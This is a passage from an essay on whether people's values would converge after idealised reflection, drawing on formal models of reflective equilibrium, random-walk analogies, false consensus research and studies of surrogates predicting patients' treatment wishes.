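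A lot also depends on how many people want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*. Someone lacks this motivation if she wants to help the poor and would keep doing so even if she learned that something else was better. Forethought thinks people mostly pursue particular things they like and don't behave as if they were ignorant of moral facts and keen to discover them. That is plausible of everyday life, though people have rarely had to act on moral truths they regarded as certain. If Forethought is right, realism predicts that people's moral beliefs will converge more than their values. Anna and Ben might agree about what is best but still each spend most of their money on their own family.

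Antirealism makes motivation less of a problem, because what a person ought to value depends on her own attitudes. The difficulty is convergence, and the argument has these steps:

1. If no moral truths exist independently of our attitudes, people will converge only if their ways of reflecting lead to the same values.
2. There is no objectively correct way of reflecting, since anyone who doubts that moral truths are objective should doubt this too.
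3. So each person reflects in the way she prefers, starting from her own intuitions.
4. A complete set of values has many details that neither facts nor consistency can settle.
5. So different people will probably settle some of these details differently.
6. Small differences in the details can destroy most of the value that one person sees in another's best outcome.

The second step is doubtful, because someone could think there are facts about how to reflect but none about what to value, as in Dai's third alternative. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply by asking why anyone should follow a supposedly correct procedure that they don't endorse. But people could use similar procedures even if none were objectively correct. For example, nearly everyone dislikes being deceived and would want reflection to correct their false beliefs.

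The fourth step is a much stronger claim because it requires agreement on unsettled details, which Forethought calls "free parameters". Two classical utilitarians might not agree on which pleasure is best, and they would also have to agree on what happiness is and what kinds of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently. People with several basic values would also have to agree on the trade-offs between them. Everyone also has to decide how to reflect, for instance how much weight to give a simple theory when it conflicts with a strong intuition.

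These details make exact agreement unlikely, but how much harm that does depends on how values combine. Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile depended on the same thing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 20 such questions, and Anna and Ben have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each. They will agree on all 20 only 12% of the time. If each answer accounts for a twentieth of the value, Ben's choices will still give Anna 90% of her best outcome on average. If each disagreement halves the value, she will get 36% on average, and if a single disagreement destroys all the value, she will get 12%.

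### Whether a shared human nature is enough

An antirealist who expects agreement can reply that humans don't need moral truths to agree, because they already have similar emotions and needs. David Hume and Adam Smith based morality on feelings they thought people shared, and the biological case for similar values gives this reply some support. Forethought answers that shared preferences are far too weak to lead two people to the same ideal future, which it compares to both picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

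The comparison is fair for experiences unlike any that humans have had. Our preferences evolved in response to food, danger, friends and rivals, and they may give us no guidance about which of a million new kinds of bliss is best. The comparison is less convincing for familiar goods and evils. Anna and Ben don't need to search through countless possibilities to agree that a child with a toothache should stop suffering, and their shared biology is a good explanation of why they agree.

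Where human nature doesn't settle a question, people may also be indifferent to the answer. If nothing in Anna's values favours one new kind of bliss over another, she loses nothing when Ben picks one for her. She loses a lot only if, after reflection, she and Ben would hold firm but different convictions about a question that had been open. Moorhouse and MacAskill have shown that human nature leaves many questions open, but this doesn't establish that people would come to care so much about their own answers that other people's seemed nearly worthless.

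## How reflection can lead people apart

Anna might end up with different values after reflection if she read the same books in a different order or trusted a different adviser. So far we have compared her values with Ben's as if each of them could reach only one set. If the sets of values Anna could reach differ widely, the difference between any one of them and Ben's may be hardly larger than the differences among them.

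### Why one person may have several results

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose program contains an instruction to maximise paperclips. This instruction alone determines what Clippy pursues, so its engineers could make it far better informed and then read the program to check that its goal was still the same. Carlsmith assumes that human brains contain nothing like this instruction. People have a tangle of desires, habits, principles and intuitions, and idealising subjectivists think a person's values are whatever the right sort of reflection would make of these. We therefore have no separate record of her values that we could use to check whether a way of reflecting has preserved them.

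More facts may not help much. If Anna cares about both keeping promises and preventing suffering, she could know every fact, including how much suffering she could prevent by breaking each promise, and still have to decide how much is enough to justify breaking one.

The order in which she meets ideas might influence that decision. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. He might have read Seneca eventually anyway, but by then he would have had different friends and convictions. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a comment on an online forum, adds that a person might have no equilibrium if her conclusions keep changing whenever she goes back over old arguments.

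In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which provides the options, and a strategy for using them. In his favourite environment, a person lives somewhere like a mansion by a lake, with an AI adviser that knows various schools of philosophy and tries not to take sides. She can talk to simulated philosophers, experience new emotions, or have copies of herself live through a different upbringing and report back. At the end, she gives the adviser an exact statement of her values. Someone with a conservative strategy protects some of her convictions throughout, while someone with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible before forming any. Gloor thinks neither strategy is better for everyone.

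Even in these comfortable conditions, small design choices could affect the result. If Anna reflects alone for years, loneliness may distort her judgement, but if she brings friends, she may drift towards their values. With the outside world on pause, she has no poverty or factory farms to fight, so she may never feel the urgency that leads some people to devote their lives to a cause. Without rivals to impress, she might think more honestly, or she might adopt ideals that she could never motivate herself to act on in ordinary life.

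The adviser can't be completely neutral either, because it has to mention one argument before another and choose how to word them. Forethought expects people to rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. It compares these people to politicians, who usually pick advisers with similar views and ask them how to achieve their goals rather than whether the goals are wrong. Anna might well choose an adviser the same way, and her first choice would then affect every later one.

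She also has to decide how much a simple theory should count against a strong intuition. Suppose she finds it plausible that only happiness makes a life go well, but recoils from the experience machine. If she cares a lot about simplicity, she will learn to ignore the reaction, but if she trusts the reaction more, she will conclude that contact with reality also makes a life go well. Carlsmith considers whether she could borrow her standard from science, where simple theories often turn out to be true. Scientists can test whether simplicity leads them to the truth, but if moral antirealism is correct, Anna has no independent truth to test it against.

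The largest differences could come from changes to her own mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that carry out a computation, which probably isn't conscious and which it can describe only as "kind of like happiness". The present Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies, but the being gravely tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculous mistake. The being may have seen something precious that humans can't grasp, or it may have become a stranger with no more authority over Carlsmith than a paperclip maximiser has. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about which has happened.

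### Choosing the procedure

Excluding brainwashing and allowing only honest persuasion may not rule out most of these results. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may see it as a trap, but if she reads it and becomes an egoist, she will think it opened her eyes. One possible test is to distrust any influence that could have led her to any conclusion at all. This would exclude a hypnotic pattern of lights, but it would also cast doubt on her love for her home town, since she would probably have loved another town if she had grown up there. The novel would still pass, because it persuades only through its content.

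Anna could let her present wishes decide which procedure counts, but she may be as torn about procedures as she is about promises and suffering. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to settle the disagreement by voting under the best system. If her present wishes decided, she also couldn't be wrong about the procedure. Yet if she learned that her favourite way of reflecting would make her stop loving her daughter, she might reasonably reject it for that reason.

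If Anna instead asks which procedure she would choose after reflecting, she first has to decide how to reflect. She could require only that she approve of the procedure once it is over, but this rules out very little. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing afterward. Making the procedure longer and more careful doesn't give her a natural place to stop. If ten copies of her spent a thousand years checking each step, she could still wonder what a hundred copies would have found in a million years.

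Carlsmith's most hopeful reply is that we can often live with this vagueness. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but some people are clearly bald. None of Anna's plausible future selves wants to spend all her resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so either would be a mistake by any of their standards. Different ways of reflecting might lead Anna to many of the same conclusions, but to different ones about matters she can't yet imagine. Ben might reach the shared conclusions too.

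When the possible selves disagree, Carlsmith thinks Anna has to choose whom to listen to, and can't discover the answer by studying them. Gloor similarly thinks people partly discover their reflective values and partly create them, and he warns that reflection may never remove the feeling of arbitrariness. Someone who keeps waiting for that feeling to pass may never settle on definite values. Gloor doesn't think this is necessarily a problem, but it means nobody could use her final values as a proxy, because she wouldn't have any.

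### Walking from a shared starting point

Forethought compares reflection to a walk to explain why people's values might end up much further apart than they are now. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Humans may agree as much as they do partly because none of them has reflected for very long.

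Forethought describes reflection as a walk that is at least partly random, and how quickly people separate depends on how random it is. Suppose Anna and Ben set off at right angles and keep straight on. They are 14 metres apart after ten metres and 141 miles apart after a hundred miles. If each of them instead turns in a random direction every ten metres, the typical distance between them after a hundred miles of walking is only about 1.1 miles, because most of the steps cancel out. (The typical distance here is the square root of the average squared distance, which grows with the square root of the number of steps.)

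A straight path represents a lasting difference between people, such as a temperament that always inclines Anna towards pleasure and Ben towards achievement. Random turns represent accidents, such as which book each of them picked up next. Both lead people apart, but they have different implications for whether one person can serve as another's proxy. If everyone starts at the same place and only accidents matter, Anna has no reason to expect a second walk of her own to end closer to her first than Ben's does.

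Technology could let people change themselves more at each step of reflection. Forethought expects that some people will stay roughly as they are, others will enhance their bodies and minds, and others will run as software and modify themselves in many different ways. Two friends who disagree slightly about whether to become less anxious might soon be reflecting with very different emotions.

Forethought's other argument concerns free parameters, the choices that remain open even after people accept the same theory. To agree on which pleasure is best, two classical utilitarians would have to compare experiences that nobody has had, including some that a person couldn't have while remaining the same person. People with more complicated theories would have further choices to make, such as exactly how quickly extra amounts of a good become less valuable, how to resolve conflicts among their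 preferences, whether consistency is worth pursuing, and how far they are willing to move from their present values.

A utilitarian who had to settle only ten yes-or-no questions could reach any of 1,024 versions of the theory. But the number of possible versions doesn't determine how likely two people are to choose the same one. If nearly everyone found the same answer to each question more natural, most people would end up with the same version. Agreeing on a theory is therefore not enough to ensure that people reach the same version of it, though something else might lead them to the same choices.

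### A pull towards the same place

A common influence on everyone's reflection could keep the walks together. Suppose that before each random step, Anna and Ben each drift a tenth of the way back towards the same point. The typical distance between them then levels off at about three steps, however long they walk. Without the pull, it would reach about 141 steps after each had taken ten thousand, and it would keep growing. With a pull of only 1%, it would level off at about ten steps. So a weak common influence can matter more than a great many accidents, if it never stops.

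Empathy, dislike of pain or a preference for simple theories might limit how far people's values move apart as they reflect. Even if Anna and Ben followed different arguments, both would keep noticing that other people's suffering troubled them. Moral truths might also limit the divergence, if people can recognise them.

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a forum post on AI and human values, asks whether such a pull exists. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process leads to the same place, as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs down to the same lake. The post begins with AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that an AI that only roughly knows what its overseer wants may still help correct its own errors, because it knows the overseer would prefer a better approximation. The post objects that the overseer's values may be distorted too.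 The overseer may give too much weight to a current ideology, dislike hearing arguments against it, or not know which new experiences are safe to try. We would then also need a basin around the overseer's true values, and the post leaves open whether there is one.

In a discussion below the post, one contributor guesses that the basin is thick in some directions and thin in others. A person with sound habits of learning can survive many errors about particular values, because those habits help her find the errors. Errors in the habits themselves are more dangerous. Suppose Anna makes two new mistakes a year and, while she has few, finds and corrects a tenth of her existing ones each year. Each mistake makes the others harder to find, so this share falls steadily, to a twentieth when she has 50 mistakes and to zero when she has 100. She will settle at about 28 mistakes if she starts with fewer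 than about 72, but will keep getting worse if she starts with more.

This explains how people who start with different views could end up with the same ones, but only if they agree about what counts as a mistake. If Ben thinks Anna's growing concern for animals is a mistake, and she thinks his lack of concern is, each could carefully correct what they see as their own errors and move further from the other.

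Another contributor suspects that even a careful process would have more than one possible end point. An AI that learns from people's corrections would also help shape the society in which the next generation grows up, so that generation would correct it differently. Each step could seem reasonable to the people alive at the time and still lead to something we would find terrible, such as a population that does nothing but stimulate the pleasure centres of its own brains. The contributor suggests favouring the end point in which humans could still survive as hunter-gatherers. This excludes the pleasure-seekers, but it would also count against people who need a daily medicine to survive, which is no reason to distrust their values.

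Reflection could pull people strongly toward different views. Anna and Ben could be in different basins, so that Anna always returns to one view and Ben to another. Their results would be stable, but neither could stand in well for the other. Humans would converge only if nearly everyone were in the same basin, or in basins whose end points are close.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

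*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) describes reflective equilibrium in enough detail for a computer to simulate how a person changes her mind. The model contains a list of sentences and valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she currently accepts, which may include the negations of others on the list. Her theory is a set of principles drawn from the same list.

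*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) illustrates the model with three judgements about killing. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters. A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of a trolley to save five workers. Someone who makes all three judgements might consider the principle that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. This principle implies the judgements about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley.

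The model gives each combination of commitments and theory three scores. Account measures how well the commitments fit what the theory implies. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness measures how close the commitments are to the ones the person started with. The overall score is

a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

where a, s and f are weights that add up to 1. The simulated person looks for the theory with the best combination of account and systematicity, then adjusts her commitments to get the best combination of account and faithfulness, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. According to DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a summary of the research, the process always stops. It has reached a full equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and her commitments are exactly what her theory implies.

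In Freivogel's example, the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The person adopts the principle and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley after all. Different weights can lead to a different answer, as the following invented scores show.

| Option | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Overall, with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Overall, with weights 0.55, 0.10, 0.35 |
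|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the principle and stop approving of diverting the trolley | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Keep all three judgements as separate rules | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Anna and Ben could therefore start with the same judgements, know the same arguments and make no errors, yet disagree about diverting the trolley because Anna cares more than Ben about having a simple theory. They can't use the model to work out which weights are correct.

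### Whether the simulated people converged

To find out how often people would reach the same equilibrium, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences with no particular content. He gave each set two random starting points, like two people with different initial views, and ran the process from all 26,000. He considered only the runs that ended in a full equilibrium, since disagreement among people who had not finished reflecting would not count against the method.

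About half of the starting points (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to only one. The rest led to two or more, because two changes sometimes scored equally well and Freivogel followed every such branch. Different people agreed much less often, reaching the same full equilibrium in only 27% of the 2,444 pairs where each starting point led to exactly one.

Freivogel also measured weaker forms of agreement, such as compatibility. Two sets of commitments are compatible if a person could accept both without contradiction. The share of pairs that were compatible rose from 7% before reflection to 31% afterwards. Some of this rise didn't require the two people's views to become more alike, because a pair counts as incompatible if either person's commitments are inconsistent by themselves, and reflection removes such inconsistencies.

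His measure of similarity avoids this problem. It ranges from 0 to 1 and treats a contradiction as twice as large a difference as a sentence on which only one person has a view. On average, similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57. Two people would score 0.57 if they contradicted each other on three of the seven sentences and agreed on the other four. If they answered by tossing coins, they would score 0.5 on average. So reflection brought people closer, but many of them still disagreed about nearly half of the sentences.

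The results depended on the weights, which Freivogel varied to check how robust they were.

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Starting points with only one result | Pairs that reached the same result | Compatible pairs, before and after | Average similarity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 |
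| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 |

Agreement was highest when systematicity had the most weight. Freivogel argues that this is because few theories are both simple and broad in scope, so people who want one have fewer to choose from. In the two runs that gave faithfulness the most weight (0.25 and 0.44), similarity hardly changed. In all these runs, both people in a pair used the same weights. Real people might differ in how much they value simplicity, which would probably make agreement rarer.

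In a second experiment, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and ran the process on each from all 2,186 starting points that contained no flat contradiction. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only about 22 different equilibria between them. He reasonably concludes that the method doesn't allow just anything. But in all 30 cases, every sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation belonged to another, so reflection ruled out most combinations of views without settling any question for everyone.

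The simulations probably exaggerate how far apart two humans would end up, because the simulated people had random starting points, whereas Anna and Ben both begin by thinking that pain is bad. The simulations probably also understate how much one person's results would vary. In the model, one person's results vary only because of ties, since each simulated person considers all the options at once and has no friends, advisers or changes of mood. Freivogel expects more varied results in realistic cases, which involve far more than seven sentences and so more chances for ties. The finding that one person's results varied less than two people's is therefore weak evidence about humans.

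### Considering one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter modelled reflection so that the order in which people consider cases can affect the result. Their simulated people meet cases one by one, as philosophers meet new thought experiments. Each case is a list of yes-or-no answers about its features. A principle consists of a central example and a tolerance, which is the number of features on which a case can differ from the example and still fall under the principle. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the principle, a person can ignore the intuition, put the case aside, change the tolerance or change the central example.

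For instance, suppose Anna thinks a doctor may end the life of a patient who is dying, in severe pain and mentally competent, but whose family objects. This is her central example, and she thinks euthanasia is also acceptable in any case that differs from it by one feature. She then meets a patient who is in severe pain and competent but isn't dying, and whose family supports euthanasia. She feels that euthanasia is acceptable here too, although two features differ.

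Anna could replace her central example with a dying patient whose family agrees, or with a patient who isn't dying and whose family objects, leaving the other features unchanged. Either choice gives her a principle that covers the two cases she has considered. Now suppose she meets a dying patient in severe pain who is no longer competent but whose family agrees. This case differs from the first new example by one feature and from the second by three. If Anna has no strong feeling about it, she will approve under one principle and disapprove under the other, so her judgment will depend on an earlier choice that seemed unimportant.

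Shared intuitions, the same initial principle and similar ways of handling conflicts all helped the simulated people agree, but they could still diverge even with these in common. One version of the model had 128 possible equilibria. If each were equally likely, two people would reach the same one by chance less than 1% of the time.

Their results may overstate the importance of order, because people in the model can't reverse a verdict on a case, whereas real people can. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule to guarantee that everyone would reach an equilibrium. In both models, people reflect without talking to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think interaction probably helps real communities agree. That interaction could include good arguments, but also the pressure to conform that makes present agreement hard to interpret.

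### Comparing a second attempt with another person's

To separate the effects of accidents from those of lasting differences, suppose we could score everyone's reflective values on a scale. A person's score would be the human average, plus a lasting shift that depends on who is reflecting, plus an accidental shift that differs each time they reflect. The variance of the lasting shifts is the between-person variation, and that of the accidental shifts is the within-person variation.

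If Anna could reflect twice from the same starting point, her two results would share the lasting shift and differ only by chance. The expected squared distance between her two results is twice the within-person variance. Anna's and Ben's results also differ because of who they are, so the expected squared distance between theirs is twice the sum of the within-person and between-person variances. The numbers below are invented.

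| Within-person variance | Between-person variance | Expected squared distance between two reflections by Anna | Expected squared distance between Anna's result and Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

In the first case, the squared distance from Anna's first result to Ben's is only a third larger than to her own second attempt, so the typical distance is about 15% longer. If she would be content to let a fresh reflection of her own settle a decision, she has little reason to refuse one by Ben. In the second case, the squared distance to Ben's result is five times as large, so she has a good reason to prefer her own reflection.

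However, more within-person variation doesn't bring Ben's result any closer to Anna's. If the within-person variance were 0.5 and the between-person variance 3.5, the expected squared distance between their results would still be 8, as in the first case, but the expected squared distance between Anna's first and second attempts would fall from 6 to 1. Accidents make Ben a better substitute only in comparison with Anna's second attempt, because they move that attempt further from her first. If she cares about the particular values she would have reached first, both Ben's result and her own second attempt could be poor substitutes.

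It also matters how she regards the other values she could have reached. She might consider any values she reached by a procedure she accepts to be hers, and be willing to act on any of them. She wouldn't necessarily say the same of Ben's values, even if they differed from hers no more than her other possible results did, because he began with different concerns. Or she might care only about which values the reflection produced, not who did the reflecting.

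Nobody knows how large either variance is. When a reader asked Carlsmith how far reflection would lead to agreement, he called it an empirical question. He guessed that agents in general would disagree a lot, and that individuals' results would be fairly sensitive to initial conditions. The order effects among philosophers are direct evidence of within-person variation, but only in answers about particular cases over a short period. Such differences might fade or grow over years of reflection.

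Researchers can't easily make someone reflect twice, because she will remember the first attempt. They could instead survey a group in detail, have its members reflect on their values at a long retreat, and compare the results of those who started with nearly the same views. If these people ended up almost as far apart as people who had started with very different views, accidents would probably matter more than lasting differences. The comparison would somewhat exaggerate the role of accidents, because people who give the same survey answers still differ in ways the survey doesn't measure. Forethought expects that each person will eventually be able to run billions of simulated reflections with different starting points and methods. Anna could then measure directly how much her own results vary, and compare them with Ben's.

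## Inferring other people's values from one's own

Nobody can yet simulate Anna's or Ben's reflections, so if Anna has to guess what Ben would value, her most readily available evidence is her own values. People often use this kind of evidence. Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport noticed in 1931 that students who admitted to cheating in an exam expected more cheating from others. For decades psychologists mostly treated such guesses as a mistake, but in the late 1980s some worked out how much a person should learn about others from herself.

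### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave the supposed mistake its usual name in *The “False Consensus Effect”*. In one of four studies, they asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse without losing course credit, and 32 did. On average, those who agreed thought that 62% of their peers would agree too, while those who refused thought that 33% would agree.

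Another of the studies dealt more directly with values. Students described themselves on 34 points and estimated how many other students were like them. Supporters of the women's liberation movement thought that 57% of students supported it, while the rest thought that 33% did. Even for bread, students who preferred brown gave higher estimates of its popularity than those who preferred white. The difference was in the expected direction on 32 of the 34 points, though it was often small.

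The effect is relative, so someone who knows she is unusual can still show it. A celibate priest realises that few men share his choice, but he may think it is less rare than other people do.

Ross and colleagues also asked the students what sort of person would agree to wear the board and what sort would refuse. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the character of people who agreed than of people who refused. Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. If Anna reacts as the refusers did, she will attribute Ben's disagreement to something odd about Ben rather than treat it as evidence about people in general.

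### A sample of one

The case for calling this irrational is that both groups of students were estimating the same number, so at least one group was wrong. They would have given the same estimate if they had all ignored their own choices.

Robyn Dawes, an American psychologist, replied in 1989 that both groups could have been reasoning well. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain his argument with an urn that holds 100 chips, some blue and some red, where every mix is equally likely. Before drawing a chip, Anna should expect half the chips to be blue. If she draws a blue one, a mostly blue urn becomes more probable, and she should expect about two thirds to be blue. Ben, who draws a red chip and doesn't see hers, should expect about one third. Their estimates can't both be right, but neither of them has made an error in reasoning. After n draws of which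 k were blue, the expected share of blue chips is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Dawes (1999) later made this point in terms of correlation. How common a trait is helps to predict whether a particular person has it. Correlation is symmetric, so learning that one person has the trait must also tell us something about how common it is. Anna's own answer is therefore some evidence of how common that answer is.

By this standard, the Stanford students did nothing obviously wrong. If they had known nothing except their own choice and had thought every level of agreement equally likely, those who agreed should have estimated that 67% of students would agree, and those who refused should have estimated 33%. Their actual estimates were 62% and 33%. But students know a good deal about other students, and anyone with other evidence should adjust her estimate less in response to her own choice. Dawes's argument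 shows that a gap between the two groups isn't proof of bias, but not that the students reasoned this way.

### How much one answer is worth

The same calculation applies to values. Suppose the question is whether knowledge is worth having for its own sake, and p is the unknown share of people who would say yes after reflection. One convenient way to model Anna's beliefs about p before she considers her own answer is a symmetric Beta(a, a) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(a−1). When a is small, most of the probability lies near 0 and 1, which fits someone who thinks nearly everyone would agree but doesn't know on which answer. When a is large, most of the probability lies near one half.

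Now suppose Anna's own answer is yes. A random person says yes with probability p, so her answer multiplies the density by p and turns the distribution into Beta(a+1, a). The mean of that distribution is the chance that another randomly chosen person agrees with her:

(a + 1) / (2a + 1)

| a | What Anna believed beforehand | Chance that a random person agrees with her | The same chance if 20 random people have all disagreed with her |
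|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | There is an 81% chance that at least nine in ten people give the same answer | 92% | 5% |
| 1 | Every split is equally likely | 67% | 9% |
| 10 | There is a 93% chance that neither answer has more than 70% support | 52% | 27% |

Anna's evidence about herself is the same in every row. The results differ so much because each row starts from a different prior belief about how uniform people are. So two people can both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether their own values are any guide to a stranger's, because the formula doesn't determine which value of a to use.

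Evidence from other questions can help us choose a, because for any a, the result in the third column equals the average rate at which two random people would agree across questions to which that prior applies. If pairs of people gave the same answer to two thirds of such questions, we would set a at 1. The surveys suggest that a should vary by subject, since people differ much more about sex and religion than about whether honesty matters more than wealth. They measure present values, so a should be smaller than they imply if we expect reflection to bring people together, and larger if we expect it to drive them apart.

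Two features of the example make projection look better than it often is. One is its symmetry. Suppose Anna is a vegan whose prior, before counting herself, was Beta(1, 4), so she expected one person in five to agree after reflection that eating meat is wrong. Her own answer should raise her estimate from 20% to 33%. That increase is a form of projection, but her best guess is still that Ben disagrees.

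The other is that there are only two answers. If people could settle on any of ten theories of what makes a life go well, and Anna starts with no idea how popular each is (a uniform prior over all the ways of dividing people among them), the chance that Ben shares her theory is only 2/11, or 18%. Each of the other theories has a 9% chance of being his, so hers is the best available guess, but it will usually be wrong.

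### How well people project

Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested whether people give their own views the right weight when predicting other people's. He had graduate students predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow student, or their own spouse. He then worked out how much weight each participant should have put on their own attitudes, given what else they knew about the target.

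Most participants (65%) would have predicted better if they had relied even more on their own attitudes, but this varied greatly with whom they were predicting. Of those predicting consumers, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting spouses. Even participants who overestimated agreement could often have gained by projecting more, because they were bad at identifying other useful information about the target and using it consistently.

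Krueger and Clement tested whether people project more than this kind of argument can justify. People who project the right amount will make errors unrelated to their own answers, but those who project too much will overestimate how many people agree with the statements they agree with themselves. Krueger and Clement gave 122 students at Brown University 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", with known national figures for agreement. The students tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they agreed with, even when they were warned about the bias or shown the correct percentage after every estimate.

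But the students would have done worse if they had ignored their own answers. Their estimates were only slightly correlated with the true percentages (0.07), and the correlation disappeared once Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers. The students also had no idea how typical they were, because those whose answers matched the national majority projected no more than those whose answers didn't. They were estimating the answers of American adults in general, and Hoch's results suggest that they might not have projected too much if they had been estimating the answers of other Brown students.

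The clearest evidence of a real bias comes from how people use information about others. In a second experiment, students estimated how many people would agree that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", then learned how one randomly chosen student had answered. A stranger's answer is statistically as informative as one's own, but in the students' final estimates their own answer made a difference of 21 points and the stranger's made less than half that.

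In a third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich board and estimated how many people had agreed to wear it. They then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then 20, all of whom had agreed. By the urn rule, after 20, someone who would have refused should expect 91% to agree, and someone who would have agreed should expect 96%. The actual estimates were 52% and 67%. The gap between the two groups narrowed only from 20 points to 15.

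Krueger and Clement conclude that projection is an egocentric habit that merely resembles good statistical reasoning. Their figures also fit a slightly different description. With no information about others, the 20-point gap was smaller than the 33 points the urn rule allows. The students' largest error was learning far too little from 20 other people, and this error was smaller when the question was about chips in an urn. Some students may also have found 20 out of 20 hard to believe, since the experiment only asked them to suppose it. The practical lesson for Anna is much the same either way. She can reasonably start from her own values, but she will be slow to give them up as a guide when Ben and his neighbours tell her something different.

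Averaging many people's guesses removes much of the bias. Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, reports estimates of how many people buy various groceries. For every product, buyers gave higher estimates than non-buyers, yet the average of everyone's estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true figures, because the two groups err in opposite directions. Anna could use the same method by asking people whose values differ from hers what they think most people would want on reflection. This would not remove an error that everyone shares, and nobody has true figures for reflective values that would reveal it.

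### Why reflective values are harder to project

Unlike a student, who knows whether she would wear the board, Anna doesn't know what she would value after reflection, so her sample of one is itself a guess. *Whose expected value?*, a forum post about how to form beliefs under uncertainty, suggests that our expectations should match our best guess about what an ideal version of us, with the same evidence but much better reasoning, would expect. The post is about estimating how much good an action would do, not about what to want, but Anna is in a similar position because she can only have beliefs about what her wiser self would say. According to the post, people who consistently asked what an ideal reasoner would think might become much less certain of their estimates.

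We can work out roughly how much this weakens the proxy. Suppose Anna has an 80% chance of correctly guessing her own reflective answer to a yes-or-no question, and Ben's reflective answer has a 67% chance of matching hers. Her guess is also right about Ben if she is right about herself and their answers match, or if she is wrong about herself and their answers differ. If her error is unrelated to whether they match, the chance of this is 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.33, or about 60%. If she is only 60% sure of her own answer, it falls to about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. She can't always fix this by getting to know herself better, because a person might reach different values if she reflected twice.

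The urn calculation also assumes that Anna is a random draw from the people she wants to predict. But someone who wonders what she would value after a thousand years of reflection is probably not typical. Suppose one person in fifty is like her in this respect and agrees with her 90% of the time, while everyone else agrees with her half the time. The chance that a random stranger agrees is then 51%. Her friends probably come from the same small group, so asking them will make her more confident but no more accurate. In earlier work that Krueger and Clement describe, students projected too much onto people in general and onto their own sex, but not onto the other sex. People seem to recognise some of the groups they belong to, but an unusual temperament or education is harder to notice when all one's friends share it.

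*Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports that the effect is larger for questions that leave more room for interpretation. People answer the question as they understand it and don't realise that others may have understood it differently. If Anna asks herself whether Ben would value freedom, she will assume he means what she does, perhaps freedom from poverty, when he has in mind freedom from taxes. They might both say yes, and her prediction would count as correct in a survey but tell her little about what he would do.

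Self-referring values are easy to predict, but one person's can't stand in for another's. Anna can quite safely infer from her love for her daughter that Ben loves his son. But the surer she is of this, the less she should expect him to put her daughter first.

### Predicting a patient's wishes

Doctors often ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted, as in the earlier case of the daughter and her father. To test how accurate the answers are, researchers ask patients who can still speak for themselves which treatments they would accept in hypothetical illnesses, and separately ask their relatives to predict the patients' choices. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 such studies and found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them for the role or had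 discussed treatment with them beforehand.

This figure is low, given how well most of the pairs must have known each other. Its closeness to the 67% that Anna gets by projecting onto a stranger when a is 1 is a coincidence. Nobody told the surrogates to rely on their own wishes, and we can't tell from the overall figure how far they did so. To interpret the figure, we also need to know how divided the patients were. If 70% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, someone who had never met any of them could be right 70% of the time by always predicting refusal. But if the patients were evenly divided, 68% would reflect real knowledge of the person.

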